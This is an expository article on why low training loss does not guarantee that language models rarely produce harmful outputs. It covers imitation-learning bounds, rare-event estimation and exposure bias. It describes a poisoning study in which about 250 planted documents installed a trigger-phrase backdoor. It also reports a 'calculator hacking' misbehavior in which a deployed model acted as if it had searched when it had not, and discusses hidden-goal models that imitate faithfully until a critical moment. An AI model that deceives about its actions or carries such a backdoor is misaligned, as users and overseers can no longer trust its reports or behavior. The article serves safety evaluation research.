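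In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) argue that rarity and badness tend to be correlated. People keep the probability of most devastating events well below 1%, so a demonstrator who almost never causes something may have a very good reason to avoid it. An increase in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should therefore worry us much less than an increase from one in a billion to 1%. Total variation distance treats the two changes as practically the same, since each moves the probability by about 0.01.

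Their paper describes a learner with a different guarantee. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the probability that the learner takes an action on its own is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it, and is zero for actions the demonstrator would never take.

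In the paper's toy example, the learner chooses restaurants for three demanding clients and considers about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 time steps, including roughly 12,300 recommendations, the learner asked for help about 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The theory bounds KL(Q||P), which averages over the imitator's behavior, whereas log loss measures KL(P||Q). If KL(Q||P) is finite, the imitator never produces events that have zero probability under P, but it may still produce rare events more often than P does. With a limit of 0.01 nats on KL(Q||P), an event with a probability of one in a million under P could have a probability of about one in 640 under Q.

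The paper's bound for rare events is much weaker. With a single step, two possible actions, a prior probability of one half on the true demonstrator, and 0.001 for the parameter that controls how many models the learner considers, the bound is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰. The results also require that the class of models contains the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many contexts, and that the demonstrator remains available to answer questions. Ordinary language-model training meets neither requirement.

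### What a test set can detect

Since the loss can't establish that harmful outputs are rare, developers have to look at the outputs themselves. If each output has probability q of being harmful, n independent samples contain no harmful outputs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 5% when q is about 3/n. A thousand samples with no harmful outputs rule out only rates above 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a developer needs about three million harmless samples and a grader that misses no harmful ones. The grader must also raise very few false alarms. If one output in a million is harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful output.

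Behaviors that the model has lost are easier to find, if someone thinks to look for them. For example, a developer can collect real cases in which the demonstrator refused and check the probability the model gives to refusing at that point. A few dozen cases are enough to reveal a drop from near-certainty to one in 22,000. No such cases exist for an event that never occurs in the data.

The largest published test of this kind is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and release, the predicted and actual rates correlated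 at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

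The study's detection threshold for new kinds of misbehavior was about 0.003%, or one reply in 33,000. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

### Estimating a small probability for one prompt

A developer can sample many answers to a single prompt and count the harmful ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) for 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most probable token, then drew 10,000 random samples per request. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

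| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single most-probable-token answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At this scale the judge's errors matter, because one false alarm per 10,000 answers would be enough to flag 63% of the requests. The judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms are spread evenly over the requests and are no more common for the other models, they can explain at most 18 points of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. A bound based on imitation loss wouldn't apply to these models because they have been trained to refuse, but counting doesn't depend on how a model was trained.

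Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model produces harmful answers. The evaluator draws answers from a second model, the proposal, which produces harmful answers more often. The evaluator then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the original model produces one harmful answer in 10,000 and the proposal one in ten. Of 500 samples from the proposal, about 50 are harmful, with an average weight of about 0.001. The sum of these weights divided by 500 is about 0.0001, the correct rate. Direct sampling would most likely find no harmful answer among 500.

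Angell and colleagues build the proposal by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Just as log loss can miss outputs that the data almost never contains, this method can miss a type of harmful answer that the original model can produce but the proposal almost never does. The samples will usually contain none of that type, so the estimate will be too low, with no sign of a problem.

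Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, so they don't need a proposal distribution. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They then copy answers in the more likely groups and discard some in the other groups. Each answer has a weight, and copying and discarding leave each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor.

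One test of the method used toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, a million direct samples put the probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, but this reference value rests on only 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of about 28%. The best version of the method averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself, but this version was still about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that grouped answers only by how toxic they already were did worse than direct sampling.

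The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused their old samples. The wider definition raised the reference probability to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, and their estimates with the better groupings were within about 2% of this. Angell and colleagues' method underestimated it at 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ because its proposal had been tuned to the narrower definition.

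### Estimating and forecasting across prompts

The probability of a failure can also depend on a rare input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) formalized this as the problem of estimating how often a particular token is the model's top choice when inputs are drawn at random from a given distribution. They used models with one, two and four layers and target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and gave each estimation method a compute budget equal to 65,536 inputs.

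One group of methods searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected for the search by importance sampling. Another group fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated to the rare output. Both groups did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling did best.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that input search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero, the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test. Their alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass the first of nine thresholds, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, the final probability is 10⁻⁹, but each step needs only a modest number of samples. The method does this with internal activations, and its accuracy depends on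 how well a fitted distribution describes them.

When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer who wants to avoid missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer that older method, even though it is less accurate.

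The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights. In *ARC progress update*, Eric (2025) describes the goal as outperforming random sampling. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for wide, simple networks with random weights, which are very different from trained language models.

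*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a large one. It measures the probability p of a harmful output for each prompt. In many of the tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence about making a dangerous substance. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, however small it is, but it doesn't cover other wordings of the same instructions. For the riskiest of n prompts, extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln p falls as a power of n.

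For example, if −ln p is 20 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 14 for the riskiest of 1,000, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.7. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is then 6.9, a probability of about one in 1,000, although no tested prompt exceeded one in a million.

Jones and colleagues used Claude models from 2024. They fitted the curve to the ten riskiest prompts in sets of 100 to 1,000, then forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some misses were large, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

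A 2026 post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, suggests that this regularity may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and forecast prompts from the same distribution, but they point out that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may put it to new uses.

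## Prompts the training data rarely or never contains

The safe-imitator argument assumes that prompts in use resemble those in training, but users can send prompts that don't. Because the total excess loss K is an average over the contexts in the training data, a model can have a very small K and still respond badly to unusual prompts.

### The bound for one kind of prompt

Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a fraction r of the data, and only the responses count toward the loss. The average excess then splits into two parts:

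K = r · K(rare) + (1 − r) · K(other),

where K(rare) is the average excess on responses to this kind of prompt and K(other) the average on responses to the rest. Neither can be negative, so K(rare) is at most K/r. A model reaches this limit if it matches the data distribution P on all other prompts.

The table shows the result of putting K/r into the event inequality for K = 0.01 nats and a task the demonstrator gets right 90% of the time.

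| Share of prompts that are of this kind | Highest possible excess on them, nats | Lowest possible share of correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.01 | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | practically 0 |

An excess of 10,000 nats is large enough to permit a model that answers every prompt of the rare kind with random tokens. A model that picks tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a loss of 11.5 nats per token. If the entropy of the correct responses is 1.5 nats per token, this model's excess loss over 1,000 tokens is 10,000 nats. For the bound to keep every probability on these prompts within 10 percentage points of its true value, K would have to be below 0.00000002 nats.

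The fraction r depends on how broadly the kind of prompt is defined. Medical questions may be common in the data, while questions about one drug in one rare condition are not. The broad definition gives a smaller K/r, but K/r then applies only to the average over all medical questions. Almost any long prompt is rare if the definition is narrow enough.

Real training data can produce behavior that depends on a very small r. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents hidden in training data changed how a model responded to one rare phrase, while the model behaved normally without it. The number was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up 0.00016%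 of the largest model's training tokens.

If the loss on those tokens rose by 10 nats each, the average loss would rise by only 0.000016 nats per token, too little to see on a loss curve. Reducing K to zero wouldn't help either, because the planted documents are part of the data and a perfect model would reproduce them. But the finding also suggests that models learn more about rare prompts than the K/r bound guarantees. The models learned a behavior that had almost no effect on their average loss, and they could presumably learn a good one from a similar number of documents.

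### Prompts the data never contains

When r is zero, there is no bound. The data distribution doesn't define a correct response, because P gives the prompt a probability of zero. The model's behavior then depends on how it generalizes.

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with an artificial language that has two rules. Each sentence contains equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data and no continuation can make it grammatical. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's.

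Reizinger and colleagues trained three groups of small transformers, the usual architecture for language models. The first group trained only on correct sentences. The second and third also trained on continuations of ungrammatical prompts. These continuations kept the numbers equal for the second group and made them unequal for the third.

| Training | Loss on held-out correct sentences | Share of ungrammatical prompts continued with equal numbers |
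|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Plus continuations with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Plus continuations with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The best-behaved group also had the lowest loss, but a gap of 0.002 nats can't account for a difference of 83 percentage points, while the extra training can. Even among the models trained only on correct sentences, the share varied from 34% to 63% between runs with different random seeds.

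Their second example concerns in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from worked examples in the prompt. They use a mathematical model of text in which prompts with n worked examples become exponentially rarer as n grows. If a predictor answers such prompts correctly, shifting probability from its first choice to its second until the second is slightly ahead raises the loss by at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each prompt. If these prompts make up one millionth of the data, K rises by less than a millionth of a nat, but the predictor's top answer is now wrong on all of them. A small K therefore doesn't imply that a model can learn in context. Since real models can, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the ability to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

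How far this tendency extends depends on how varied the training data is. In the experiments of *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task corresponded to a direction in space, and the training tasks covered only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, transformers solved new tasks inside the covered region and failed outside it. With wider coverage, they also solved tasks in directions left out of training. In a noisier version, the change came at about 135 degrees. A test set drawn from the training tasks wouldn't show a developer whether a model can solve tasks outside the covered region, because both kinds of model do well on it.

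### Equal loss, different behavior

In ordinary language models, too, the loss leaves much of the behavior undetermined. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) gave the first systematic evidence. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate its entropy and confirm that the models' losses had almost reached it. They then tested how useful each model was for a new classification task, either by training the whole model further or by fitting a simple classifier to its internal activations.

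Models with nearly the same loss performed differently on these tests. Performance kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, larger models did better than smaller ones, and models from a training procedure designed to harm later performance did worse than normally trained ones. In most of the tests, the new task used text from the same distribution as the training data, so unfamiliar text did not cause the differences. The models made almost the same predictions but had different internal representations of the text, which affected their performance after further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues found that performance correlated with flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the model's parameters change slightly.

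Those models were small and their data artificial. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. It modifies the training algorithm to favor parameter changes that help on many sources of data at once over changes that help on one source at the expense of another. One setting controls the strength of this preference. The table compares the study's 3-billion-parameter models with one trained on the same data by the standard algorithm, AdamW.

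| Training | Loss | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, strength 0.01 | 1.598 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, strength 0.04 | 1.600 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, strength 0.10 | 1.602 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, strength 0.40 | 1.622 | 37.7% |

The model with the lowest loss was not the most accurate, and the model with the highest loss was slightly more accurate than the one trained with AdamW. At a strength of 0.10, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 59%, compared with 44% for AdamW, but accuracy on one set of difficult science questions fell from 33% to 30%. Two 1-billion-parameter models had the same loss to three decimals, 1.826, but average accuracies of 21.9% and 23.6%.

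The K/r bound helps explain how this can happen. On the mathematics problems, the losses of the two 3-billion-parameter models differed by 0.032 nats per token. If such problems make up a thousandth of the training data, that difference changes the average loss by only 0.00003 nats.

However, "the same loss" is only approximate here. A difference of 0.004 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is too large for Pinsker's bound to be informative. These experiments are therefore consistent with the bounds on sampled text, but they show that models whose losses look equal to a developer can differ in ways that users would notice.

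Lower loss still tends to help. Chen and colleagues also tried Muon, an algorithm that lowered the loss by 0.029, and average accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found the same tendency, with exceptions, in five groups of models. Within each group, the models differed only in weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training. In every group, a model with lower loss sometimes reasoned better after fine-tuning than one with higher loss, but in three groups it sometimes reasoned worse. In one of those three, a model with a loss of 2.706 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than one with a loss of 2.609.

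### A learner that asks when its models disagree

A learner that considered many explanations of the data at once might notice when a situation was new, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that averaging the explanations isn't enough. For every model of the demonstrator, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event happens for the first time and then predicts different behavior. Data from before the event can't change the two models' relative weights. If the second model takes 20 more bits to write down, and each extra bit halves a model's prior weight, it keeps about a millionth of the first model's weight. The average therefore gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take.

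More data doesn't eliminate the problem, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The 2022 learner of Cohen and colleagues, which chose restaurants in the earlier toy example, replaces the average with a minimum over the plausible models and asks the demonstrator with the leftover probability. It decides which models are plausible as follows:

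1. The learner starts with a finite or countable set of models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight.
2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its own actions don't count as evidence.
3. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models above it.

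Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The second model has a third of the top two's combined weight, so it is plausible. The third has only 8% of the top three's combined weight, so it drops out, as does the fourth. Suppose also that the first model gives "approve", "reject" and "escalate" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The learner then approves with probability 0.6, rejects with probability 0.2, never escalates on its own, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2.

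In an unfamiliar situation, models whose predictions have matched until then may diverge, which lowers the minimums and makes the learner query the demonstrator more often. This also limits the damage from a model that predicts the demonstrator faithfully until a critical moment and then predicts actions that serve some other goal. As long as the true demonstrator is also among the plausible models, such a model can only increase the number of queries. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post that introduced the work, presents this as the work's main attraction for safety, but cautions that such hidden goals may still be hard to eliminate in practice.

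### What the theorems guarantee

Earlier theory of imitation assumed a long series of separate episodes, like a driver who gets a new car after each crash. Cohen and colleagues' theorems cover a single life without resets, in which one mistake can change everything that follows. Write w for the prior weight of the true demonstrator, A for the number of possible actions, and θₜ for the probability that the learner asks at step t. All the main bounds contain the quantity

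s = A (24/w + 12)/α³.

By the theorem on limited querying, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most s. The learner may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For instance, θₜ = 1/√t is allowed, since the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum. The bound also implies that the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most (t²s)^(1/3), which grows more slowly than t.

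Another theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true demonstrator stays among the learner's plausible models at every step.

The theorem on unlikely events starts from the chance p that some bad event happens within t steps when the demonstrator makes every choice. Let q be the chance that the event happens when the learner is in charge and the truth stays plausible throughout. Then

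q ≤ p · exp((t²s/q)^(1/3)).

At each step, the learner's own probability for an action is no higher than the demonstrator's. Asking adds at most θₜ times the demonstrator's probability, so the total is at most (1 + θₜ) times that probability. Over a whole history these factors multiply, and their product is small if the learner seldom asks. But the number of questions is limited only on average, and the learner might ask far more than usual during a very rare event. Allowing for that weakens the result a great deal. For very small p, the limit on q shrinks roughly as 1/(ln 1/p)³, so squaring p divides the limit by only about eight. The theorem also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action.

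The toy example shows how far performance can exceed these guarantees. In each run, the learner had to learn how often each of three clients wanted each of four restaurant features. Each frequency was one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrators. A client quit once the recommendations were 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own.

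With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the learner was very cautious. After 1,000 steps, the leading model assigned one combination of features a probability of 0.22, but the learner used 0.11 because a model with only about one four-millionth of the weight still counted as plausible. The learner still made only about 487 queries per run.

If all 531,441 models started with equal weight, s was about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem then limits the expected number of questions to 6 × 10¹⁹, far more than the number of steps in the run, which was under 33,000. For bad events, the limit is below 1 only if p is less than exp(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorems show that querying fades and that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but they don't explain the good results in the example.

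### The obstacles to using it

All the theorems assume realizability, which means that the set of models contains the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues hope a close approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it.

The threshold α is also hard to choose. It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, which is unknown because developers don't know the demonstrator's policy. If α is too large, the learner may discard the true model, and if it is ten times too small, s becomes a thousand times larger. Because α has to be below w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Under a prior that halves for each bit of length, if the demonstrator's shortest description takes 1,000 bits, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and s exceeds 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. Observing the demonstrator first could raise w considerably, provided the wrong models' early predictions differ from the true model's.

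Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call the learner intractable with a realistic set of models and leave open how to approximate it. One substitute is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the data. Networks that share an inductive bias could all output the same wrong action.

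*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related but more practical algorithm that takes its models as given. The user has k models, chooses a number s of them to rely on, and sets a limit of R rounds. (This s is unrelated to the s in the theorems above.) In each round, the algorithm draws a complete output from a randomly chosen model and computes that output's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

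Suppose one of three models produces a certain harmful output half the time, the other two do so once in a billion times, and s is 2. If the algorithm draws that output, it accepts it with a probability of six in a billion. In general, the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. The user doesn't need to know which models those are or what counts as harmful. This bound holds for each prompt, however rare, whereas K limits only an average over prompts.

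The guarantee depends on how safe the models already are. If they all respond badly to an unfamiliar prompt, the algorithm does too. An attacker would have to plant a behavior in more than k − s of the models, but models trained on the same web pages might all learn it from the same documents.

The algorithm also requires the safe models to assign similar probabilities to whole outputs, and small differences per token add up. If two models differ only as much as the fair coin and the 55% coin did over 1,000 tosses, and s is 1, the algorithm accepts an output in about 11% of rounds. With 20 rounds, it still gives no answer about 10% of the time, and the limit on its risk of harm is 20 times the safer model's risk. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial distributions and images, and warn that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little.

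## Whether small next-token errors add up over a long output

A model can also reach unfamiliar contexts through its own output, because it trains on text that people wrote but generates by continuing its own. One odd token leaves it with a prefix unlike those in the training data, and its next token may be worse. Researchers call this error amplification or exposure bias. A common comparison is a self-driving car that learned from careful drivers and slowly drifts off the road. Those drivers stayed in their lane, so the car's training data had few examples of steering back.

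### How one slip can spoil the rest

The classic analysis, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), studies programs that copy a demonstrator in driving and video games. It shows that the total loss from their errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the learner acts for T steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. In the situations the demonstrator reaches, the learner chooses a different action with probability ε on average. (This ε is a probability of error, not the excess loss e.) The probability that the learner ever leaves the demonstrator's path is then at most Tε. If it leaves, its total penalty over the rest of the run can exceed the demonstrator's by at most T. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

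*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes does grow this fast. The formula it quotes fits a learner that has to repeat one of two symbols T times and does so by copying the previous symbol, but flips it with probability ε. Given a correct prefix, the learner is wrong with probability ε. When it continues from its own output, symbol t is wrong if the learner has flipped an odd number of times so far, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. The table adds up these probabilities for ε = 0.001.

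| Length T | Expected mistakes on correct prefixes | Expected mistakes on its own output | The bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Lengthening the output from 10 to 100 symbols multiplies the number of mistakes by 86. The growth then slows, because a second flip restores the right symbol. A language model that slipped from British into American spelling could behave similarly. Each new word would match the spelling of the ones before it, and a test on human-written prefixes would show an error rate of only one in a thousand.

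### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to change the situations in which the learner trains. Their methods start with the demonstrator in control and hand over to the learner gradually, over several rounds. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, is simpler:

1. Train a learner on trajectories from the demonstrator.
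2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

If the final learner disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most a single wrong action could add to the total cost if the demonstrator took over right after it. A driver who takes over a car that has drifted slightly can steer it back within a few steps, so u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

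DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes the general advantage of such interactive training as the chance to learn to recover from mistakes. Ordinary pretraining has no equivalent of step 3, because the corpus is fixed and nobody corrects the model's own drafts.

### LeCun's argument

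Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, used a similar calculation in a talk at Harvard to argue that language models are "doomed". If each token has a probability ε of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, an output of T tokens is correct with probability (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, 90% of outputs are correct at 100 tokens, 37% at 1,000 tokens and one in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. He added on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still calling such models doomed in September 2025.

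The formula has an exact counterpart among the bounds on K. Suppose the demonstrator is always correct. At every correct prefix, the model makes an unrecoverable error with probability ε, and otherwise chooses among the correct tokens in the same proportions as the demonstrator. The model then gives each of the demonstrator's tokens 1 − ε times its true probability, so the excess loss is −ln(1 − ε) per token. Over T tokens,

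K = −T ln(1 − ε), and therefore exp(−K) = (1 − ε)^T.

Incorrect outputs never occur in the data, so by the event inequality the model produces them with probability at most 1 − exp(−K). At least a fraction exp(−K) of its outputs must therefore be correct. In LeCun's model the fraction is exactly exp(−K), so his formula describes the worst case for a given K. Other patterns of errors with the same K often give far more correct outputs.

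In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but treats whether the assumptions hold as an empirical question. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

The calculation requires the same error rate at every token of every output. Suppose instead that the model never errs on half of its prompts and has an error rate of 0.002 on the other half. The average is still 0.001, but 57% of outputs are correct at 1,000 tokens and 50% at 10,000. Errors may also cluster at a few hard decisions. If an answer contains five decisions, each of which the model gets right 98% of the time, and everything else is routine, the answer is correct 90% of the time whether it is a paragraph or ten pages long. The 99% junk model is an extreme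 case, because nearly all of its excess loss falls on the first token and its share of good outputs is 1% at every length.

The calculation also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. A comment in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in words can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error then falls as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. Even slow recovery makes a big difference when only the end of the output matters. If a model goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and gets back on track with probability 0.01, it has about a 91% chance of being on track at the end of a long output.

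A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from a slip, however. If the demonstrator never slips, prefixes that contain a slip have no weight in the loss. Real text contains false starts and corrections, so a model can learn from them, but if such contexts are rare, the excess loss on them can be large even when K is small.

### A bound that does not depend on length

Neither T²ε nor (1 − ε)^T tells a developer how large ε will be after training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied this for a learner that minimizes log loss, as language models do. They assume realizability, so one of the M candidate models equals P. Training picks the candidate with the lowest total log loss on n trajectories from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance h between that candidate and P, measured over whole trajectories, satisfies

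h ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n.

The length T doesn't appear. The reason is that the lowest total log loss means the highest probability for the n trajectories taken together, and each trajectory counts as a single draw, however long it is. The proof takes only a few steps:

- Consider a candidate Q at squared distance h from P. Training can prefer Q to P only if the product of the ratios Q/P over the n trajectories is at least 1.
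- For one trajectory from P, the average of √(Q/P) is Σ √(PQ), which equals 1 − h/2. For n independent trajectories, the average of the product is (1 − h/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nh/2).
- A quantity that is never negative and has this average can reach 1 with a probability of at most exp(−nh/2).
- With M candidates, the chance that training picks any candidate at squared distance h or more is at most M exp(−nh/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

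With a million candidates, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 1%, h is at most 0.0037. The average of a score that ranges from 0 to 1 can therefore fall by at most √h, or about 6 percentage points, whether the outputs are 10 tokens long or 10,000.

For large networks, counting the candidates gives a bound too loose to be useful. A billion parameters of 16 bits each have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln M is about 11 billion. Because h never exceeds 2, the bound is uninformative until n passes 11 billion trajectories. Foster and colleagues also give versions for infinite classes that use better measures of complexity, but the result is mainly useful for showing how the error changes with n and T.

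The bound is independent of T only if M doesn't grow with T. If a model has separate parameters for each position, each position multiplies M by the same factor, so ln M is proportional to T. Transformers avoid this by using the same parameters at every position.

### Predictable and random demonstrators

To apply the bound to performance, suppose every trajectory gets a total score between 0 and R. Foster and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is deterministic (it always makes the same choice in the same situation), the learner's average score is at most 4Rh below the demonstrator's. In the example above, with R = 1, this bound is 1.5 percentage points instead of 6.

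The proof replaces the error rate per step with the probability that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in a trajectory. Two runs with the same random events are identical until the first disagreement. This probability is therefore the same whether the learner or the demonstrator is in control, so the calculation doesn't have to account for unfamiliar situations.

An error rate per step contains less information because it leaves out how the errors are distributed across trajectories. Suppose a learner errs on 1% of steps in trajectories of 1,000 steps. These errors may spoil only 1% of the trajectories if they all fall in the same few, but they affect nearly all of them if they are spread out. The older analysis bounds only the rate per step, so its final bound has to cover the case where the errors are spread out, which makes it looser by a factor of T.

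A random demonstrator sometimes makes different choices in the same situation, as people do when they write. The main term in the bound on the score gap is then √(6σ²h), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect its expected score. σ² is at most the variance of the demonstrator's total score, so it doesn't grow with T when the range of scores is fixed. But the gap shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. Making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trajectories if the demonstrator is deterministic, and about a hundred times as many if it is random. Foster and colleagues prove that the slower rate is sometimes unavoidable. Estimating the odds of a coin toss has the same limit, since n tosses leave an error of about 1/√n.

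If each step adds at most one point to the score, R equals T. Keeping the total gap below a fixed number of points then requires on the order of T trajectories if the demonstrator is deterministic, and can require on the order of T² if it is random. A random demonstrator also needs only on the order of T trajectories when no single choice can change the expected future score by more than a fixed amount.

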